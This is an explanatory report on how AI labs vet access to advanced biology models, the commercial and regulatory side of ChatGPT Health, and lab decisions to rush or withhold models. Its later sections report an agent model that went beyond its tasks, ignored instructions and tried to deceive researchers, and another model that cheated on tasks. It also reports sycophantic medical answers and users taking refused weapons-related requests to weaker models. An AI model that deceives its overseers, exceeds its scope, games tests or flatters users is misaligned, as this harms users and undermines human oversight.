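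Anthropic began rolling this out in the autumn and let eligible customers use Fable in the meantime with zero data retention, meaning it keeps no record of their requests. It announced that interim arrangement for Fable, so it may keep more records of what verified biologists do with Mythos. If it extends customer review to them, the review can catch a thief or a dishonest employee but is unlikely to catch misuse that the customer's management approves of. Anthropic would then have to rely mainly on the automated checks.

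Anthropic's Safeguards Team watches for violations. Under the *Usage Policy* (2026), the company can limit, suspend or end a user's access even if it only suspects a violation.

### OpenAI's controls on Rosalind

OpenAI uses a separate model, GPT-Rosalind, for its most advanced biology work, while Anthropic loosens the filters on a general model. An organisation needs an Enterprise or Business agreement with OpenAI before it can apply for access to GPT-Rosalind, and a subscription does not guarantee approval. University laboratories in the US can apply through an academic plan with its own checks.

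During the preview, applicants filled in a form that OpenAI staff reviewed. OpenAI's *Request access* lists beneficial use among the criteria, meaning the organisation must be doing legitimate scientific research. Applicants also had to meet requirements for governance, security and oversight, according to eWeek's *GPT-Rosalind*. OpenAI approves particular users as well as the organisation and decides which workspaces and products they can use, so a scientist at an approved company does not get Rosalind automatically.

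For less specialised work, OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* describes a tier in which vetted organisations use the company's general models for legitimate biology, after giving details of themselves and their planned work. OpenAI has also run a programme that gives selected institutions a less restricted version of its services. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". The programme admits only institutions with service agreements. These agreements give OpenAI a way to enforce its rules, but requiring them also means that only customers can get an exception.

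OpenAI has usually kept API requests for up to 30 days to check for abuse, with exemptions for some approved customers. Because access to Rosalind depends on OpenAI's approval, OpenAI can also withdraw that access.

Both companies widened access during 2026. Most of the table comes from their own announcements, but eWeek reported that Rosalind started with US customers, and HLTH (2026) reported that some biologists could use Mythos 5 in June.

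| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April | – | Rosalind preview for approved Enterprise customers in the US |
| June | Fable 5 blocks almost all biology; selected biologists get Mythos 5 | – |
| August | Fable answers most everyday biology questions; first participants join the verification programme | – |
| September | Mythos 5.1 for a limited set of US organisations | Rosalind for eligible organisations worldwide |
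| November | Expanded programme takes applications for Mythos 5.2 | – |

### What vetting can and cannot catch

Verified access adds accountability that a filter alone does not provide. When a filter blocks anonymous users, they can open new accounts and rephrase their requests. An approved organisation has signed a contract under its own name and risks its reputation if it misuses the model, and the lab can compare its requests with the project it described. The lab can also help these researchers without loosening the filter for everyone else.

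The main weakness is that a dangerous project can come from a respectable institution. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had tried to use Claude for work that could support biological weapons. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that one request was for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, to spread more easily and evade immunity. According to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), the applicants belonged to a group with ties to a military research institute. When Claude refused, they took the request to another AI model with weaker safeguards.

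The other cases involved toxins, bird flu and the family of viruses that includes smallpox. One of the toxin projects may well have been meant to lead to painkillers and antidepressants. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that all the pathogens in the report were existing public health threats, so studying them was not suspicious in itself. He would want to know about the scientists' publications, their funding and the institution's affiliations to judge whether the research belonged to a weapons programme. A lab's reviewers can look up much of this, but they are poorly placed to find out what a government does in secret.

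Some of the researchers had used dummy accounts or intermediaries to reach models that Anthropic does not offer in their countries. Koblentz pointed out that they might have wanted secrecy or just the best available tool. Verification makes such evasion harder, but it also makes an approved account more valuable to steal. Anthropic says that thieves have already used enterprise customers' credentials to misuse AI models. There seems to be no public case of anyone misusing an approved biology account at either company.

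There also seems to be no published outside audit of whom the companies approved or turned down. Anthropic has commissioned outside tests of its cybersecurity filters, and biologists took part in its tests of what Mythos can do, but neither set of tests examined how it vets customers.

Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching the five cases and publishing them. But he objected that this was voluntary, because no US policy requires anyone to assess frontier models for biological risks that threaten national security. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, also calls for federal action. SecureBio found that the biological abilities of frontier models are still rising, even when it counts refusals against their scores. If that trend continues, the labs' decisions about whom to approve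 for access will matter more with each model.

### Safety judgement or commercial exception

A lab that vets its own customers earns money when it approves them. OpenAI, for instance, can sell Rosalind only to organisations it has approved. Anthropic charges the same for Mythos as for Fable, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). But it still gains if an approved drug company uses Claude more. Anthropic also has its own drug programmes, so when it vets a drug company, it may be deciding how good a model a future competitor can use.

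Some exceptions bring in little or no revenue. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announces that OpenAI will pay for trusted developers to use Rosalind to build defences against biological threats. This is good evidence that OpenAI does not approve organisations only for their fees, although free access for a few developers costs it little and is good publicity.

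Customers influenced Anthropic's filters. In its September announcement, the company presented the changes as a response to "feedback we've received from customers on price, data retention, and safeguards". No public record shows investors asking for wider access at either company. Changes made in response to customers can still be safe, and a filter loses very little protection when it stops interrupting people who ask about their blood tests.

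The wider access to Mythos is harder to judge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety report on the 5.1 models, concludes that Mythos could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It also concludes, with some uncertainty, that the model cannot yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Approved users are mostly trained biologists, so the model's value to experts matters more here than what it could teach a beginner. If a later model could do the work of those rare experts and Anthropic kept adding customers without stricter checks, sales would be the more likely reason.

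Outsiders would need several records to settle the matter for either company. The most useful would be the number of applications it rejected and why, especially if a small laboratory and a large customer had proposed similar work. It would also help to know whether sales staff can appeal a refusal and who decides appeals. Comparing the dates of test results and contracts would show whether the safety evidence came before the exception. Having cut off a large paying customer over a biosecurity concern would be much stronger evidence of a company's independence than any written policy.

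## ChatGPT as a health product paid for by subscriptions and advertising

Anyone with an account can ask ChatGPT about chest pain, whereas OpenAI vets the scientists who use Rosalind. During 2026 OpenAI built products around medical questions for patients, doctors and hospitals. It also began showing advertisements to users who pay little or nothing, so part of its income now depends on what users click on and buy.

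### From symptom questions to medical records

People used ChatGPT for health long before OpenAI had a health product. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) describes Americans consulting AI when they first feel unwell, prepare for an appointment, or have an insurer refuse to pay. A survey in EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI* found that 84% of US consumers who use AI for health information use ChatGPT and 49% use Google's Gemini.

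On 7 January 2026 OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health to a small group of users. They could connect Apple Health, diet and fitness apps and, in the US, their medical records, which the company b.well retrieves from healthcare providers. According to MedCity News (2026), Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of applications, complained that patients otherwise had to download files from several health systems and upload them all to ChatGPT. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) interpreted the launch as a commercial move too, meant to keep users engaged and put ChatGPT between consumers and whole industries, including healthcare.

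OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) presented the product as a separate space and promised that health information would "never flow back" into other chats. OpenAI dropped the separation when it launched Health to US adults in July. By then, more than 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health, up from 230 million in January. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 70% of the early testers' health conversations had taken place outside the separate space. Users can now let ChatGPT use their records in any conversation, and they must approve each use unless they choose to always allow it.

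Users may well have wanted this, since a food allergy matters when choosing a restaurant. It also makes the records useful to far more of OpenAI's business than a separate health tab would.

Health is available on every consumer plan, but subscribers can get better answers. At the July launch, free users got GPT-5.5 Instant, while subscribers could use GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI called its strongest model yet for health.

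### Products for hospitals and doctors

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Healthcare, business software for hospitals, a day after ChatGPT Health. Staff use it for research and paperwork. AdventHealth, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center and Cedars-Sinai were among the first to adopt it, according to AJMC (2026). Hospitals keep control of their patients' data, and OpenAI does not train models on it.

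OpenAI later connected ChatGPT for Healthcare to Epic, a leading supplier of electronic medical records (Fierce Healthcare's *ChatGPT for Healthcare unveils new integrations with Epic, public health data sources*). In November it added agents that can operate other healthcare software on a user's behalf (OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*). OpenAI also offers a version for individual professionals, ChatGPT for Clinicians, which launched in April (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Treats Healthcare With New ChatGPT for Clinicians*).

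Anthropic announced similar products within days of OpenAI's January launches. Claude for Healthcare gives hospitals and insurers access to billing codes and to the coverage rules of Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. Anthropic also let Americans on its paid plans connect their own health records to Claude. In February it promised to keep Claude free of advertising. That removes one conflict of interest, but people who cannot afford a subscription cannot connect their records.

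### Marketing and terms of use

OpenAI said in January that Health was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". In the same announcement, it offered help with understanding test results, planning a diet and weighing insurance options, and described the result as "support that people can trust". *AI as a Healthcare Ally* goes further and includes the example of a tax professional in San Francisco who used ChatGPT to help coordinate urgent care for her mother in Indonesia.

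OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid using its services for tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Some users took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop discussing their health. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health research, replied that the rule was not new and that ChatGPT would keep helping people understand health information.

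Information and advice are hard to keep apart once the model has someone's records. A general explanation of cholesterol is information, but an explanation of why one patient's cholesterol rose after a change of medicine, with suggestions for what to ask the doctor, is deliberately tailored to that patient. OpenAI advertises this tailoring. The disclaimer is still worth having because some users will take it seriously, but OpenAI can hardly expect most people to treat a personalised answer as general information.

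### OpenAI's own tests

OpenAI measures the quality of models' health answers with HealthBench, a test it released in 2025. It worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to write 5,000 realistic conversations in 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The doctors also wrote about 48,000 criteria for judging the answers, such as whether a reply tells the patient to call an ambulance. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, awards points for meeting the criteria and deducts points for harmful statements. A model's score is the percentage of available points it earns, so a score of 60 does not mean that 60% of its answers were right.

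A harder version, HealthBench Professional, followed in April 2026. It has 525 cases based on clinicians' work, and in about a third of them doctors deliberately tried to make the model fail. According to the abstract, which Wizwand reproduces, OpenAI chose the cases from a pool of 15,079 and favoured those that were difficult for its own recent models. The scores below come from Wizwand's *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional*, except GPT-5.6 Sol's, which comes from LLM Reference.

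| System | Score |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 60.5 |
| ChatGPT for Clinicians, using GPT-5.4 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |

Doctors answered the same cases with unlimited time and access to the web, and scored below all of these systems. The result is impressive, and the choice of cases probably made the test harder for OpenAI's models than for its competitors'. But OpenAI designed the test, and also uses HealthBench to guide how it develops its models. A doctor who writes a short, correct reply can lose points for leaving out things the criteria reward. The cases also test answers to professionals, who can spot a mistake more easily than a patient.

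### Independent tests

Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published the first independent safety test of ChatGPT Health in *Nature Medicine* on 23 February 2026. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) summarises the work. The test covered triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. Clinicians wrote 60 short case descriptions in 21 areas of medicine, and the researchers collected 960 responses by presenting each case in 16 variations, changing details such as the patient's race, sex and access to care.

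*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found that ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies tested. It recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but missed cases of approaching respiratory failure and of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Digital Health Insights (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health also sent roughly 65% of the non-urgent cases to a doctor. In some cases the model correctly described the danger in its explanation but then advised the patient to wait.

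The advice also changed when someone in the case played down the symptoms. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) gives an odds ratio of 11.7 for a shift towards less urgent care. If one answer in ten would otherwise have shifted, that ratio would raise the share to more than half. This weakness is realistic because relatives often say a patient is probably fine. Warnings about suicide appeared inconsistently. The researchers found no significant effect of race or sex.

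OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and that it keeps updating the model. The first point is partly fair, because a real patient can answer follow-up questions and the researchers chose cases to cover the range of urgency. The study therefore does not show that ChatGPT mishandles half of emergencies in ordinary use. But a product that can explain why a patient is in danger should not then tell the patient to wait, whatever the format of the question.

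The researchers tested Health when GPT-5.2 was OpenAI's main model. OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 Instant is much better at recognising when someone may need urgent care and at asking for missing details, and that every GPT-5.6 model beat GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional. So the newer models may have fixed much of the problem. Running the same 960 prompts again would be an easy way to find out.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a randomised study from Oxford, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some participants could use one of three chatbots, and a control group could use any other source they liked. When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right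 level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

Participants often left out important details, and the models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024) mixed good and bad suggestions that a layperson could not tell apart. A newer model that asks better questions might close much of the gap, but a benchmark without human users cannot show that.

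The evidence is more encouraging when a professional reads the answer. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits to Kenyan clinics run by Penda Health, which worked with OpenAI on the project. Clinicians whose software used GPT-4o to warn them of possible mistakes made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. The share of patients who later said they felt better did not clearly differ between the two groups. The result supports OpenAI's hospital products more than its consumer one, because the clinicians could ignore a bad warning.

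### Why OpenAI turned to advertising

Sam Altman told an audience at Harvard in 2024 that he saw advertising as a last resort for OpenAI and that combining ads with AI was uniquely unsettling. In January 2026 the company announced a test of ads in ChatGPT, and the ads appeared in February for American users of the free plan and the cheapest paid plan.

Friar defended the decision at Davos as a way to pay for wide access. The company's mission was to benefit humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay", she said, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026). This is a serious argument, because ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, most of whom do not subscribe, and every answer costs OpenAI money. But Friar also said the company needed a strong business model, and it was about to raise $110 billion from investors who would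 want to know how free users could pay for themselves. No public contract or filing shows that an investor asked for ads, and the need for revenue is enough to explain them.

Annualised advertising revenue reached $1 billion less than 200 days after the ads launched, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Friar put it at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) notes that the last figure may be a seasonal peak. Even $3 billion is only about 6% of OpenAI's total annualised revenue of about $50 billion.

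In April, OpenAI expected $2.5 billion from ads in 2026, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Notches $1 Billion Ad Milestone*. A generous estimate would assume an annual pace of $1 billion from February to August, $2 billion from September to November, and $3 billion in December. That adds up to about $1.3 billion for the year, roughly half the forecast.

David Dugan, OpenAI's advertising chief, said in June that the company was aiming for $100 billion in ad revenue by the end of the decade, according to investingLive's *OpenAI targets $100bn in ad revenue by end of decade* (2026). That would be more than a quarter of the $350 billion in revenue that OpenAI's July plan assumed for 2030. At the December pace, ads bring in about $3 a year per weekly user, and the target would require $100 per user if the number of users stayed the same. OpenAI can reach the target by adding users, showing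 more ads, charging more for each ad, or allowing ads in more kinds of conversation.

### Which health conversations can carry ads

OpenAI has already moved the boundary for health once.

| 2026 | Rule on health |
| --- | --- |
| February | No ads near health, mental health or politics |
| April | Medical advice no longer excluded as a whole category |
| November | No ads in sensitive personal health conversations; approved US health advertisers allowed case by case |

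The first rule comes from OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*. *OpenAI Opens ChatGPT Ads to Some Health and Finance Advertisers*, by the marketing agency TechWyse, describes the April change. The current rules, from 20 November, are in OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) and bar ads when a conversation concerns serious mental distress or a sensitive health condition of the user, a relative or a close friend. A passing mention of such a condition does not necessarily block ads.

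A general question about treating sleep apnoea might therefore carry an ad, while a question from someone just diagnosed with it should not. The distinction is sensible, but people often ask about their own illness in general terms because they are embarrassed or in a hurry. OpenAI relies mostly on automated systems to place ads and acknowledges that some will appear where they should not.

In the US, OpenAI may approve ads from insurers, hospitals, urgent care clinics, dentists, and sellers of medical tests and dietary supplements. It may also approve disease awareness campaigns, which drug companies often fund. It rejects ads for experimental treatments, high-risk procedures and products that exploit people's distress, and it generally allows no medical advertising outside the US. A hospital group could therefore buy ChatGPT for its doctors and advertise its clinics to ChatGPT's users.

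OpenAI has a commercial reason to avoid excluding all advice, because advertisers value people who are about to decide something. In OpenAI's own research from mid-2025, 9.2% of queries involved consultation and advice and another 8.5% involved decisions and solving problems, according to AdExchanger's *I asked ChatGPT where my ads were*. OpenAI has not said that it changed the rule in April because of revenue, and a ban on every medical topic would also have covered harmless questions about sunscreen or running shoes.

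### Could advertising change the answers?

OpenAI says that ads are separate from ChatGPT's answers and do not influence them, and that advertisers cannot see private conversations. There seems to be no public evidence that an advertiser has changed a health answer. The more plausible worry is that if managers judge a new model partly by how much people use it, they may prefer one that keeps users talking, even though the best reply to a person with a suspected heart attack is short and ends the conversation.

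A similar problem arose without ads in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Users posted examples in which it praised someone for stopping their medication. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signals that had limited flattery. So training a model to please people can make its health answers worse. It is not yet known whether advertising adds to that effect.

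OpenAI reports that in most campaigns, advertisers now pay by the click or aim for an outcome such as a purchase. That reduces OpenAI's incentive to prolong conversations, but gives it a reason to favour answers that lead to something a user can buy. For example, it may earn more by suggesting that a tired patient book a blood test than by suggesting that they sleep more and see how they feel in two weeks.

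OpenAI also has reasons to resist this pressure. Subscriptions and business customers bring in far more revenue than ads, and many of those customers would leave if they stopped trusting the answers. Researchers could check whether ads affect the answers by asking the same health questions from accounts with and without ads, having doctors compare the replies, and repeating the test after each new model. OpenAI could make this easier by publishing which measures of user activity it considers when deciding whether to release a model.

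### When a chatbot is a medical device

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA infers what the maker intends from its labels, advertising and other statements, so the disclaimer "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" has legal value as well as warning users. The FDA may still consider the software a medical device if the rest of the marketing contradicts the disclaimer.

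In 2016, Congress exempted two relevant kinds of software from regulation as medical devices. The first is software for maintaining a healthy lifestyle that is unrelated to disease. The second is software that supports doctors' decisions, if it does not analyse medical images or signals and the doctor can independently review the reasons for its recommendations. The FDA issued new guidance on both subjects on 6 January 2026, the day before OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health.

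The guidance on wellness products lets more wearable devices report measurements such as blood pressure without FDA review, if their makers promote them only for general wellness. The FDA previously considered software that offered a doctor a single recommendation to be a medical device. Under the guidance on decision support, it now does not intend to enforce its device rules on such software if only one option makes clinical sense and the software meets the other conditions.

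These changes help OpenAI's hospital products more than its consumer one. The exemption for decision support covers software for health professionals, not patients, and a question about whether sudden breathlessness needs an ambulance is not about general wellness. The FDA can still choose not to act against low-risk software. FDA commissioner Marty Makary said that month that the agency did not plan to pursue tools such as ChatGPT or Google that simply provide information. OpenAI is therefore unlikely to face FDA action as long as officials see Health as information, but a different commissioner could take another view without any change in the law.

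The European Union also starts from the maker's intended purpose, but its rules for software are stricter. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. A general chatbot can stay outside the regulation, but that would be harder if its maker promoted it for interpreting a patient's results.

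OpenAI left the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain out of the January launch and limited the July launch to the US. It did not give a reason. Medical device law and Europe's strict rules on health data are possible explanations.

### Privacy gaps

A hospital that uses ChatGPT for Healthcare can sign an agreement that binds OpenAI to HIPAA, the main US law on medical privacy. HIPAA applies to healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that handle data for them. It does not generally cover records that patients give to a consumer app, so a blood test result can lose that protection when a patient shares it with ChatGPT. The Federal Trade Commission can still punish a company that breaks its privacy promises, and some states, such as Washington, have their own laws on consumer health data.

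OpenAI promises not to use connected health records, or conversations that draw on them, to train its main models or target ads. Other conversations about health follow the user's ordinary training setting. OpenAI's ad system may also use context from a person's wider use of ChatGPT, depending on the country and settings. Someone who types in a diagnosis therefore has a weaker guarantee than someone who connects a hospital account, although the policy on sensitive conversations should keep ads out of the chat that mentions the diagnosis.

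Deletion has limits too. If a user disconnects a source, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, and b.well deletes the medical records it holds, according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health*. But anything ChatGPT has already repeated in a conversation stays until the user deletes that conversation. Courts can also stop a company from deleting data, as in 2025, when a judge in *The New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would normally have deleted. The order lasted several months.

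### Lawsuits over harm to users

The best-known case concerns mental health. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI and Altman in a California court that August. They say that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They later alleged that OpenAI had weakened its rules on suicide to keep users engaged. They also allege that the company shortened the model's safety tests.

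OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had got around its safeguards, and that its terms barred minors from using the product without a parent's consent. It has since added parental controls and age estimation. Seven more complaints followed in California that November, four over suicides and three over psychological harm to people who survived. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real support.

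Another suit concerns ordinary medical advice. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records* (2026) links to the network's report on a man who alleges that ChatGPT gave him bad medical advice and manipulated him. A plaintiff in such a case normally has to prove that the advice caused the injury and that the product was defective or the company careless. OpenAI can cite its disclaimers and the user's own choices in its defense. In response, the plaintiff can cite the marketing and ask why OpenAI invites people to connect their medical records to a product it tells them not to rely on for treatment.

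## Decisions to hurry, delay or withhold a model

The Raine family claims that OpenAI shortened its safety tests for GPT-4o, whose launch journalists have examined closely. OpenAI hurried the launch, apparently to get ahead of Google. OpenAI and Anthropic later changed their safety rules with competitors in mind, but in the autumn of 2026 both held back models they could have sold.

### Short tests at OpenAI

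OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. That July *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests into about a week and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that executives wanted to take attention away from Google, and that safety staff had nine days, worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their results. OpenAI told the *Post* that the launch had been stressful for its teams but that it had not cut corners.

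The tests covered four dangers: help with cyberattacks, help with biological and similar weapons, the ability to persuade people, and the ability to act without human control. According to the *Journal*, the first results suggested that GPT-4o was safe enough, but a later analysis found that it exceeded an internal standard on persuasion. OpenAI's published safety report rated that risk "medium", and its rules allowed release at that level, so a longer test might well have led to the same decision. None of the four categories included months of conversation with a teenager in distress, the subject of the Raine lawsuit.

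Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned the week of the launch. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough compute. His account is good evidence about OpenAI's priorities, though he was describing several months of disagreement and not this launch in particular.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI now gave its staff and outside testers days to test new models, when they had once had months. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, which was released in April 2025. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster and that it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

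Automation saves time on tests that already exist, but it helps much less with dangers that nobody expected. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that some dangerous abilities turned up only two months into the work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had three weeks with o3, which it called a relatively short time, but still found that the model tried to cheat on a small share of its tasks.

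### Safety rules with an exception for competition

Each lab publishes a safety framework, which sets out the tests and safeguards a model needs before training or release continues. A few days after the *Financial Times* report, OpenAI revised its framework to say that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, to check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to remain more protective than the other developer.

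There is a reasonable argument for such a clause. If anyone can already use a competitor's model to plan an attack, OpenAI adds little danger by selling a similar one, and it might reduce the danger by winning customers from the less careful company. But if every lab reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether the conditions held, while it was losing sales. The promise of a public announcement is the most useful part, because outsiders would at least know that OpenAI had used the clause. There seems to be no public case of it doing so.

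Anthropic had a similar exception in a footnote to its 2024 policy. Since 2023 it had promised to pause the training of more powerful models if it could not make its safeguards adequate in time. TIME reported that the company dropped this promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic also gave reasons that had less to do with rivals. The science of testing was too immature to show clearly whether a model had crossed one of the policy's danger thresholds. One company acting alone probably could not achieve the strictest security levels, which were meant to keep out thieves working for governments. The US government had shown little interest in regulating AI, so Anthropic could not expect a law to hold its competitors to the same rules.

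Only the behaviour of competitors explains why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. It is also hard to tell whether a model is dangerous and to protect it from theft, but those problems might just as well have led the company to wait.

The new policy requires Anthropic to publish regular risk reports and a plan for improving safety, and to match or exceed its competitors' efforts. According to TIME, the company will still delay development if it believes both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. That condition is narrow because the leading labs are so close together that each could honestly believe it was not in front.

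Anthropic had announced $30 billion of new investment twelve days before the change. Kaplan denied that the company was giving in to market incentives, and no public document shows an investor asking for the change. The funding may have made growth more urgent, but the timing alone is weak evidence that it influenced the decision. Anthropic raised money so often that almost any decision would have fallen near a funding round.

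### Which Astra model OpenAI withheld

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026. It confirmed the decision on 28 September and said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI launched an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna later that month, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*.

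OpenAI cancelled one version but continued developing the product. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, and by late November the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra. It is unclear to what extent GPT-6.2 is a corrected version of the cancelled model.

Those faults were serious in a model meant to work as an agent, because the less a person watches an agent, the more it matters that the agent does only what it was asked to do. Kobie (2026) reports in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that OpenAI said the model did not stay within the scope of its tasks. Gangwar, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, adds that it failed to follow instructions and tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

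The timing makes a purely commercial explanation less likely. The news that OpenAI was withholding the model came a day before its annual developer conference, according to AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026), and the company would have liked to show a new model there. It was also trying to raise money that autumn. OpenAI publicly gave safety as its reason, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports.

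But an agent that opens applications without permission is also a bad product. Business customers might have stopped using it after the first incident, and a lawsuit could have cost more than the launch earned. OpenAI had also just launched three other models, so it had less to lose by waiting. A harder test of its judgement would be a model that customers loved and that endangered only other people. Even so, this is a clear case of a lab turning down an early launch because of what its tests found. The board's safety committee can also delay a release, but the public accounts do not show whether it had to.

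### Two resignations

In the same month, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic. Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%, though Hubinger judged current models to be low-risk. In giving that estimate, Hubinger conceded much of Coxon's argument about the danger, but the estimate leaves open whether Anthropic increases or reduces that danger.

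By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

OpenAI could support that reply by citing GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had cancelled days earlier. Robinson may still be right, because a company can make a good decision about one model while routinely giving the people who test and document its models too little time or influence. Whoever writes the safety reports is well placed to notice this.

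The two resignations are better evidence of how the labs treat safety than of who is pressing them to hurry. Neither Coxon nor Robinson seems to have publicly linked a particular release to an investor.

On the day of Anthropic's stock market debut, Coxon spoke to more than 100 people who had gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build more capable AI, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

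### What Anthropic delayed in November 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Eleven days later Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), in which he called for laws to slow AI development and listed steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily, including several delays.

| What Anthropic is holding back | For how long |
| --- | --- |
| Pretraining of its next generation of models | At least six weeks, from November to January |
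| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers are good enough |
| Use of each new frontier model for capabilities research | 14 days, as an experiment |

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. Amodei wanted the six-week pause in pretraining mainly to improve the security of the model weights and alignment, meaning how reliably a model acts as people intend. He wrote that no incident had prompted the pause (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic may extend the pause if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

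This six-week delay applies to the start of training. The pause in releases is separate, concerns models that Anthropic has already built, and has no end date. Some news reports confused the two. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the six weeks as a delay to a public launch. Amodei wrote that Anthropic has pushed back some launches because the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models need. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model further. Customers can still use the current Claude models, as Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

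*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. The wait gives the company some time to notice a problem in the model before it helps to build its successor. Amodei wants governments to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

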